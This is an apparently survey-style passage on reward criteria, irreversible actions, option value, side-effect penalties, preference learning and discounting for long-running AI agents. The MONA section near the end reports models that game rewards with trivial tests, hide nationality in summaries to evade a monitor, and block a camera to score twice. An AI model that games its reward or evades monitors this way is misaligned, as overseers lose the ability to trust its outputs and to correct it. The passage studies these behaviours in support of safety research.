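As with permanent gains, the result depends on whether the loss is truly permanent. If the agent escapes the trap with probability r at each step, its expected loss there is 1/r, and the gamble is worth taking if r is above one in a million. If r is exactly 0, no gain is large enough to justify the gamble. Refusing is therefore prudent when the designer has good reason to think an inescapable trap exists. But if the designer merely cannot rule one out, the same rule makes a guess about tiny probabilities outweigh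 everything the agent knows about ordinary gains and losses.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists studied lost options before AI researchers did. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a government deciding whether to preserve or develop land, when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. They found that preservation has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, that the usual comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

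Suppose developing a valley now has an expected value of 10, and preserving it forever has a value of 8. The usual comparison favors development by 2. But suppose the government can also wait for a survey. Half the time, the survey shows that development is worth 16, and the government goes ahead. Otherwise it shows that preservation is better, and the government keeps the 8. Waiting is worth

½ × 16 + ½ × 8 = 12,

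so it beats developing now by 2.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, stresses that the result also holds for a decision-maker who cares only about expected money, so risk aversion isn't the reason to wait. Learning can never lower the value of waiting, because a government can always ignore what it learns.

Waiting is worth 4 more than preserving forever, but not all of this gain is quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, splits it into the simple option value, which the government gains from being able to develop later even without new information, and the quasi-option value, which it gains from the information. The split depends on how much developing later would be worth without the survey.

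| Value of developing later without the survey | Simple option value | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 or less | 0 | 4 |

Under Traeger's rule, the government should develop now only if the net benefit of doing so exceeds the sum of the two option values. In the top row, the net benefit is 2 and the sum is 4, so waiting is better by 2. Comparing the net benefit with the quasi-option value alone would wrongly suggest a tie.

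Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a related measure in finance, which subtracts the value of the best "now or never" choice from the value of the best choice when waiting is possible. In this example it is 12 − 10 = 2 in every row. The two measures differ in the lower two rows. Fisher had argued that they are equivalent, and Traeger credits a 2005 paper by Mensink and Requate with showing that they are not.

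An agent that compares whole policies needs no separate term for option value. "Wait, then decide" is one of its policies, and that policy's expected rewards already include the benefit of what the agent will learn. Without discounting, the agent may wait for a very long time. Suppose the reward per step is 10 after developing at once, 8 while waiting, and 12 on average once the survey is in. Because the survey brings a permanent gain, any finite wait is worthwhile without discounting, whereas an agent with discount factor δ = 0.99 waits at most 68 steps.

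Waiting helps only if it brings information. The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a third condition for quasi-option value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the government can learn the value of development only by developing, waiting will not produce a survey, so in the lower two rows the government should develop at once.

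### Why agents cannot find traps safely by trial

Many learning agents are in the position Hanemann describes, because they find out what an action does by taking it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0. Swapping the two outcomes doesn't change how the agent makes its first choice, because it has no evidence about them yet. In at least one of the two versions, it therefore picks the bad action with probability at least ½ and loses at least ½ per step in expectation, forever.

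Researchers measure such losses by regret, the expected reward an agent gives up over the first m steps compared with the best informed policy. Learning succeeds by this measure if the average regret per step tends to 0 as m grows. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) explain that worst-case regret in general environments grows in proportion to m, because the agent can fall into a trap. To do better, they assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that, as t grows, the expected best discounted value still available at step t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, depends less and less on whether the agent has followed the best policy or the worst one up to then.

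With a fixed discount factor, an environment can fail this condition even if it has no traps. Suppose an agent that would otherwise earn 1 per step can undo any mistake by spending ten steps without reward. At δ = 0.99, the agent loses 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10% of the scaled value, over those ten steps. The loss is the same at step one million, so the difference doesn't tend to 0 and the environment doesn't count as recoverable. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend a discount function whose horizon lengthens over time, for example in proportion to √t. The loss from ten steps then tends to 0, and every finite process in which the agent can always get back is recoverable.

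Their agent uses Thompson sampling. It draws one possible environment according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. They prove that in a recoverable environment, with a suitable discount function, the agent's regret per step tends to 0. Without recoverability, a discounting agent's regret per step may not tend to 0 even if the agent knows the environment. Suppose the trap in the earlier gamble is certain instead of having a 0.001 chance. An agent that knows this and has δ = 0.99 still takes the 1,000, because it values the permanent loss at only 99, and its regret eventually grows by 1 at every step.

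Leike and colleagues also warn about asymptotic optimality, a popular standard of success that requires only that the agent eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. An agent in a trap meets this standard trivially, because all its actions are equally bad. To meet the standard in every environment, an agent has to explore all the traps, since any of them might lead to high reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a general version of this result for agents that meet a strong form of the standard. Unless the environment offers near-maximal reward forever, such an agent eventually makes every conceivable event either happen or become inaccessible to it. For example, the agent eventually is either destroyed or becomes unable to destroy itself.

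Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort the literature by whether it assumes that every error is recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge of what is safe, or that the agent can ask for help. Yu and Heidt's map of possible transitions is a form of prior knowledge.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let an agent query a mentor and multiply its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. They show that, in general, an algorithm either keeps querying the mentor or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn without the risk of catastrophe, the agent can also learn it when catastrophes are possible, and its rate of queries tends to 0.

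The 2025 paper extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In each state, the agent may ask the mentor to show what it would do. The agent assumes that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states, so it asks when a state is unlike anything it has seen. Over a run of known length T, its total regret and number of queries both grow more slowly than T, even when the process has traps and infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier result that implies this.

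The guarantee has three limits:

- The agent's regret is relative to the mentor. If the mentor doesn't recognize a trap, the agent may walk into it too. In an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy (2019), which Plaut and colleagues describe, an agent can outperform a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses.
- The bound on regret grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To cut the bound per step by a factor of ten, the run has to be 10,000 times as long if n = 1, and 10²² times as long if n = 10.
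- Regret that grows more slowly than T can still grow without limit. A total loss of √T is only 0.001 per step after a million steps, but it has already reached 1,000. The guarantee is therefore about the long-run average, and the finer criteria can still rank the agent below its mentor.

### Penalties for irreversible side effects

An older approach was to change the reward. A designer who forgets to mention vases gives the robot no reason to spare them, so researchers tried to penalize irreversible changes in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores how easily an agent in state s can reach another state x by

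R(x; s) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent needs and the maximum is over its policies. If x is five steps away, R is 0.59 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching x, so a state that takes a million steps to restore counts as intact. This matches the undiscounted criteria, under which a delay has no cost in itself.

One method penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains that such methods usually measure changes against a baseline in which the agent does nothing. A later method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes an action if it substantially changes how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. The idea, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), is that an action that greatly affects many goals probably also greatly affects the one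 the designer cares about.

Such a penalty can stand in for option value if the designer sets it well. Suppose the agent in the valley example compares only two options, developing now (worth 10) and preserving forever (worth 8). A penalty above 2 makes it hold off. If the survey later shows that development is worth 16, the agent will still develop if the penalty is below 8. A larger penalty blocks development permanently.

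Without discounting, how often the agent incurs a penalty also matters. Any permanent gain, however small, outweighs a penalty incurred only once. But if the agent incurs the penalty at every step while the state remains out of reach, the loss is permanent, and no finite gain outweighs it.

These methods did not transfer easily to more capable systems. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) notes that the methods need to observe the state of the environment, which limits them to simple settings such as grid worlds. Later work changed the setting or the method. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism* lets the designer use any scoring function, adjusts the weight of the penalty while the agent runs, and formally bounds how often the agent violates its limits.

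*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) proposes a "reversibility shield" for robots that learn without anyone resetting them. The shield estimates a discounted probability that the robot can get back to its starting conditions after an action, and overrides the robot if the estimate is below a threshold. The shield's training relies on an oracle that labels the irreversible states, so the robot does not have to discover them. Because of the discounting, a slow but certain return to the starting conditions can score the same as a quick but unlikely one.

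For agents built on language models, the question has become whether a tool call, such as deleting a file or sending a payment, is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this work back to the side-effect penalties. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four groups: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can be compensated for at a cost, and those that cannot be compensated for. It argues that only better tools, not a better model, can reduce the costs of the last two groups, for example by adding a way to cancel an order.

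*POLAR* (2026) scores actions using similar distinctions. An action with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, a compensable action loses a share that depends on the damage, and an action with an external side effect scores 0. The score reflects whether someone can undo the action, but not how long the harm lasts. An embarrassing email and a leak that allows theft forever would both score 0 because their effects are external, although the email causes a one-off loss and the leak a permanent one.

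In the most detailed test so far, *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort 536 tools into five levels of reversibility. They ran a guard that requires approval for hard-to-reverse actions on 2,158 recorded runs. The guard stopped the relevant action in all 29 runs with an attributable attack, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing stopped it in 18. The guard required only nine extra approvals across 1,209 harmless runs. The reversibility labels are less reliable, since only 75 of the 148 ratings approved by an AI-assisted reviewer matched the registry that the guard uses.

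### Does it matter who gets the repayment?

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation directly protects only the agent's own options. The criteria for reward streams have a related gap, because they depend on how much reward arrives and when, but not on who receives it.

Suppose an agent serves Ana and Ben, and its reward at each step is the sum of their well-being. One plan takes 1 unit of well-being from Ana today and gives her 1 unit next week. Another takes the same amount from Ana today but gives 1 unit to Ben next week. Both plans produce the same reward stream, so any ranking of streams must rank them equally.

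If Ana bears a loss, repaying her later can compensate her, provided she is still there to receive the repayment and it is worth as much to her then. Repaying Ben instead restores the total but doesn't compensate Ana. The difference between restoring the total and compensating the person matters most when the loss is a death. Plaut and colleagues treat a car crash as irreparable because a self-driving car cannot make up for it by driving superbly afterwards. But under an additive criterion, if the designer enters the crash as a finite one-off loss, even one of −1,000,000, enough small conveniences for later passengers will outweigh it.

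An agent can also make every person worse off while its total rises at every step. One such scheme reverses the signs in Jonsson's Ordeal and keeps the rewards bounded. Each person gains something and then loses slightly more, while the next person gains more than that person loses.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | +1/2 | −2/3 | | | −1/6 |
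| Second person | | +3/4 | −4/5 | | −1/20 |
| Third person | | | +5/6 | −6/7 | −1/42 |
| Everyone, including later people | +1/2 | +1/12 | +1/30 | +1/56 | |

The step totals are all positive and sum to about 0.69, so every criterion that satisfies Strong Pareto ranks the scheme above a stream of zeros. The lifetime totals are all negative and sum to about −0.31. Each person's loss coincides with a larger gain for someone else, and the sequence of people never ends.

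A designer could respond by keeping a separate account for each person and forbidding plans that leave anyone worse off overall. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* similarly puts a limit on harm to the people affected before any other objective. Such a rule would block the scheme in the table, but it can allow permanent losses. In Jonsson's depletion example, the choice determines who is born later, so no specific person is worse off. There is therefore nobody to compensate, and the rule allows a loss of 1 in every later period.

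Jonsson's own proposal is to list lifetime well-being by date of birth, which rules out both depletion and the scheme in the table. But an additive criterion still sums those entries, so a gain to someone born in period 5 can cancel an equal loss to someone born in period 1.

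## Which criterion should the reward of a long-running agent use?

A designer who specifies an agent's rewards must also decide how to compare rewards that arrive at different times. The table lists six ways to do this. In the delay column, the later reward is slightly larger than the reward given up for it.

| Criterion | Ignores a finite cost that the agent never repays | Accepts repayment after any delay | Accepts any finite cost for a permanent gain | Has a best policy in every finite Markov decision process |
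|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite window | if the cost falls after the window | no | no | yes |
| Fixed discount factor | no, but late costs count for little | no | no | yes |
| Long-run average | yes | yes | yes | yes, but often with many ties |
| Catching-up | no | yes | yes | no |
| Limit-discounted | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Blackwell optimality | no | yes | yes | yes |

None of the six criteria both counts every uncompensated loss in full and limits how long the agent may take to make up for a loss. A criterion that weights all dates equally counts late losses in full, but it must also count in full any late gains that make up for earlier losses.

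### One investment and one deferred cost

Suppose the machine upgrade from the section on overtaking, which raises every later reward from 1 to 1.1, costs 50 instead of 5. The cumulative difference from the status quo is

s_T = −50 + 0.1(T − 1),

which reaches 0 after 500 steps of gains. An agent that counts only the first 200 steps sees a loss of 30.1 and rejects the upgrade.

The same agent can accept a much worse plan. Suppose it can run the machine harder, which yields 1.1 per step for 200 steps, but the machine needs a repair at step 201 that reduces the reward by 50 and returns the machine to its normal yield of 1 per step. Compared with running the machine normally, this plan gains 20 within the window but has a net loss of 30 over any longer period.

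| Criterion | Upgrade | Running the machine harder |
|---|---|---|
| 200-step window | −30.1, reject | +20, accept |
| Discount factor 0.99 | −40.1, reject | +2.0, accept |
| Discount factor 0.999 | +49.9, accept | −22.8, reject |
| Long-run average | +0.1 per step, accept | tie |
| Catching-up, limit-discounted, Blackwell | gain without limit, accept | −30, reject |

A longer window would fix the first mistake but wouldn't prevent the second kind, because the agent may find a plan whose losses come just after the new cutoff. The plan would still gain 20 within the window no matter how large those losses were, even if the repair cost 50 million or the machine broke down for good.

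Moving the window forward with the agent helps only partly. At step 2, the window includes the repair at step 201, and the rest of the plan now scores −30.1. The agent will then cancel the plan if it still can, but this is too late if the first step already made the repair unavoidable.

For a finite problem with reliable forecasts, the limit-discounted criterion is probably the best of the six for specifying what the designer wants, and Blackwell optimality can then choose among tied policies. But both depend heavily on claims about the distant future, such as whether a gain is permanent. A designer who cannot check such claims has a reason to train the agent on a shorter horizon, but then needs another way to detect losses beyond that horizon.

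### What can a reward and a discount factor express?

A standard learning agent receives only numbers, whatever criterion its designer prefers. The "reward hypothesis" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton is that numbers are enough, because every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out when this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. For the hypothesis to be true, the ranking has to satisfy five axioms.

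- Completeness: it ranks every pair of lotteries, possibly as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change their ranking.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The earlier axioms called Continuity make different demands.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

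The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They give every history a score u, and a designer could reward each step by the change in that score. But the reward for a step might then depend on everything that had happened before it. The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Bowling and colleagues prove that all five axioms hold exactly when the score of step t followed by history h is

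u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the reward r(t) and the discount factor γ(t) depend only on the step itself.

For example, suppose one history is worth 10 and another is worth 2. Adding the same first step before both, with γ(t) = 0.9, shrinks the gap between them from 8 to 7.2. With γ(t) = 1, the gap stays at 8, and delay alone doesn't reduce a history's value. If the two histories are equally likely, an agent with γ(t) = 1 is indifferent to which of them an extra step delays.

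Because γ(t) can vary, this form covers several of the criteria in the table. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a constant γ of 1 gives undiscounted totals. A factor of 0 excludes all later rewards, so an agent that observes a clock can have a 200-step window.

The theorem concerns finite histories. For policies that never stop, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if its first n steps are at least as good for every sufficiently large n. This is von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion applied to policies. With γ(t) = 1, they show that the policy with the higher long-run average reward is better. If the averages are equal, the one with the higher bias is better, provided that the running totals of reward minus average converge.

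For the robot that alternates between working and recharging, these totals do not converge, so the odd job with a reward of 0.5 stays unranked even though the goal ranks every pair of finite histories. Two designers could agree on every reward and discount factor and still disagree about how to rank the odd job. Bowling and colleagues describe their assumption as one simple option among several, and a designer has to choose among these separately from the rewards.

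Some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a designer wants the most output, provided that the expected safety margin is not negative.

| Option | Expected output | Expected safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half C | 3 | 0 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But mixing each with C reverses the ranking, since both mixtures stay within the limit and the one with B produces more. This reversal violates Independence. A cap on the probability of entering a trap violates Independence in the same way, so a designer who wants such a cap has to impose it separately from the reward.

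Goals that penalize variance can violate the fifth axiom. Suppose chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then picks 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should pick the opposite of what chance gave it, so that the total is always 1. No reward that depends only on the current step can make this the best policy. In this case, the designer can fix the problem by letting the second reward also depend on the first outcome.

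*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) replaces overtaking with the limit-discounted criterion, which does rank the odd job. The paper assumes as an axiom that some reward expresses a person's preferences under this criterion, and studies how to learn that reward from the person's choices.

### Judging unfinished behavior

In this kind of learning, an evaluator watches two short clips of an agent's behavior and picks the better one, and a program fits a reward function to many such choices. Choosing is difficult because a clip may stop in the middle of a plan. Suppose an agent has lost 1 unit of reward that it can recover later, and the clip ends before it does. Judged by reward so far, the agent is 1 unit worse off than if it had done nothing. Judged by expected total reward, it has lost nothing if it will recover that unit, but the evaluator has to guess whether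 it will.

Marklund and Van Roy compare three models of how evaluators score a clip:

- Partial return adds up the rewards in the clip.
- Cumulative advantage adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available, as the evaluator sees it.
- Bootstrapped return adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds V, the evaluator's estimate of what will follow from the final state.

The third model can go wrong when applied to the debt. Suppose the evaluator trusts the agent to repay, so V is 1 when the agent owes 1 and 0 when it owes nothing.

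| What the agent does in a one-step clip | Reward | V at the end | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| owes nothing, does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| borrows 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| owes 1, waits | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| owes 1, repays | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the program treats evaluators' clip scores as partial returns, it wrongly uses the last column as the rewards. Waiting in debt then appears to earn 1 per step, because the evaluator expected the agent to repay. An agent trained on these rewards would borrow once and never repay.

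Partial return is a common assumption. Marklund and Van Roy credit Christiano and colleagues (2017) with popularizing it, and note that the rewards learned in that work already seemed to include what evaluators expected to happen next.

Cumulative advantage has a different weakness, which Marklund and Van Roy illustrate with a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The evaluator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which the robot moves left. If a program is given the true layout and assumes the evaluator knows it too, it infers that the left edge itself is valuable. With bootstrapped return, the mistake affects only V, so the learned reward stays correct.

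Their Alignment Theorem assumes that the evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the endless future they imagine following the first to the one they imagine following the second. Some pair of functions r and V then reproduces all the evaluator's choices, and in any such pair, r expresses the evaluator's preferences over endless futures. This holds even if the evaluator's beliefs about what happens next are wrong.

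The proof subtracts the long-run average reward of the imagined future from each reward. Suppose the working robot, whose average is 1, takes an extra step to do an odd job with a reward of 0.5. If two clips are otherwise the same and end in the same state, the one with the extra step scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 relative to the other. The compensation principle gives the same result.

To test the method, Marklund and Van Roy simulated two evaluators who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One knew the walls were solid, and the other believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered their shared reward from either evaluator's choices. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1.

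Learning was slower when V varied more between states, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out. For debts, this suggests comparing clips that end with the same amount owed. The evaluators were simulated and followed the model exactly, so the experiment does not show how well the model fits real people.

The theorem also applies only if the evaluator imagines a future whose long-run average reward does not depend on how the clip ended. The upgrade that raises every later reward to 1.1 breaks this condition, and so does a trap. The value of having the upgrade grows without bound, so no finite V can represent it.

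### Discounting to shorten a model's reasoning

Discounting can also be used to penalize delay. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes computing time. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason more briefly by rewarding a correct answer with γᴷ instead of 1, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is the discount factor. A wrong answer earned 0.

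They justify this with Blackwell optimality, under which a policy has to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1. If a model answers correctly with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, its expected discounted reward is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)).

As γ approaches 1, the first factor dominates. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest available accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers. Ayoub and colleagues prove that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many policies.

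The discount factor γ may have to be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and uses 100 tokens, while another is right 91% of the time and uses 200. The more accurate policy has the higher expected discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.99989. At γ = 0.999, its expected discounted reward is 0.74, compared with 0.81 for the shorter policy.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four open models from 2024 on mathematics problems, with and without discounting. The table gives six of their twelve comparisons.

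| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
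| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Across all twelve comparisons, responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 percentage points. The large gain on AIME 2025 is weak evidence that brevity improves reasoning, because that test has only 30 questions and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them.

The accuracy matches partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues chose γ. They reported the setting with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy was at least as high as without discounting. The theory guarantees that a suitable γ exists but does not give its value in advance, so a developer has to train an undiscounted model first and then search for γ.

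The method has other drawbacks. In a separate test on a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy. A model that changes too quickly may learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so Ayoub and colleagues penalized large departures from a recent copy of the model. They also discounted only the reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because models sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. Discounted training also produces less text per attempt, so they sometimes had to generate more attempts for a fair comparison.

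The guarantee suits tasks that end, where each answer has a maximum length and earns a single reward. In these tasks, the policy that is best as γ approaches 1 is therefore also best without discounting. An agent that runs indefinitely has no final answer, and its designer still has to decide how much weight to give early losses relative to later gains.

### Restricting an agent to plans its overseer understands

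Discounting correct answers by a factor close to 1 still rewards an agent for planning ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes that reward altogether to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behavior that its designer did not want. Reward hacking is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps, because an early step can look harmless and still make a later evaluation unreliable.

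In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to high rewards later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", sets the discount factor to 0, so later rewards don't affect how training treats the current action. An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the future and adds an approval score to the immediate reward. The overseer must not base this score on what happens afterwards. The sum works like a bootstrapped return for a one-step clip, with the overseer's forecast in place of V.

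Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

In the first, the model wrote up to ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automated rater scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten training runs per method.

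In the second, the model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then made decisions from its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalized any mention of nationality found almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's barely changed.

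The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents with a long planning horizon blocked the camera with one box so they could score twice, while a MONA agent with accurate approval scores pushed in one box, as intended. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Farquhar and colleagues therefore suggest an intermediate version that counts real rewards over a finite window of fixed length, then adds the overseer's approval as an estimate of what lies beyond it. A longer window generally makes the agent more capable but gives it more room for reward hacking.

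MONA's main drawback is lower performance, because an agent trained this way has no incentive to learn a good strategy that its overseer cannot recognize as good. As an example, Farquhar and colleagues cite a move in the board game Go that experts at first took for a mistake when the program AlphaGo played it. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they expected developers to be able to detect and correct reward hacking in those systems.

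It also doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, the model could write good tests and then code that listed the expected answers. The protection disappears if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the model again hid nationality in its summaries.

The podcast host Daniel Filan raised a further doubt in a 2025 interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. If trivial tests are as correct as thorough ones, rewarding correctness gives the model no reason to avoid the trivial ones. Lindner replied that the rater probably also favored thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team had not run the experiment with a rater that checked correctness alone. So MONA removes the incentive to prepare a reward hack, but the agent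 may still prepare one unless the overseer rates the preparation at least slightly worse than normal work.

Filan also raised an objection Richard Ngo made to this kind of training in 2020. An overseer has to imagine an action's consequences to approve it, so the agent can learn to choose actions whose imagined consequences are better than the real ones. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, but they argue that this is easier to guard against than a plan spread over many steps.

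Under MONA, the overseer still needs a criterion to set the approval score. In the upgrade example, the agent loses 50 at the first step, so it buys the upgrade only if the approval score exceeds 50. An overseer who looks 200 steps ahead would credit the upgrade with 19.9, and one who discounts at 0.999 would credit it with 99.9. Under the limit-discounted criterion, the gains are unlimited, so no finite score represents them. If the agent can raise its immediate reward by 0.1 by running the machine harder and delaying the repair, it will do so unless the overseer foresees the repair and lowers the action's score.
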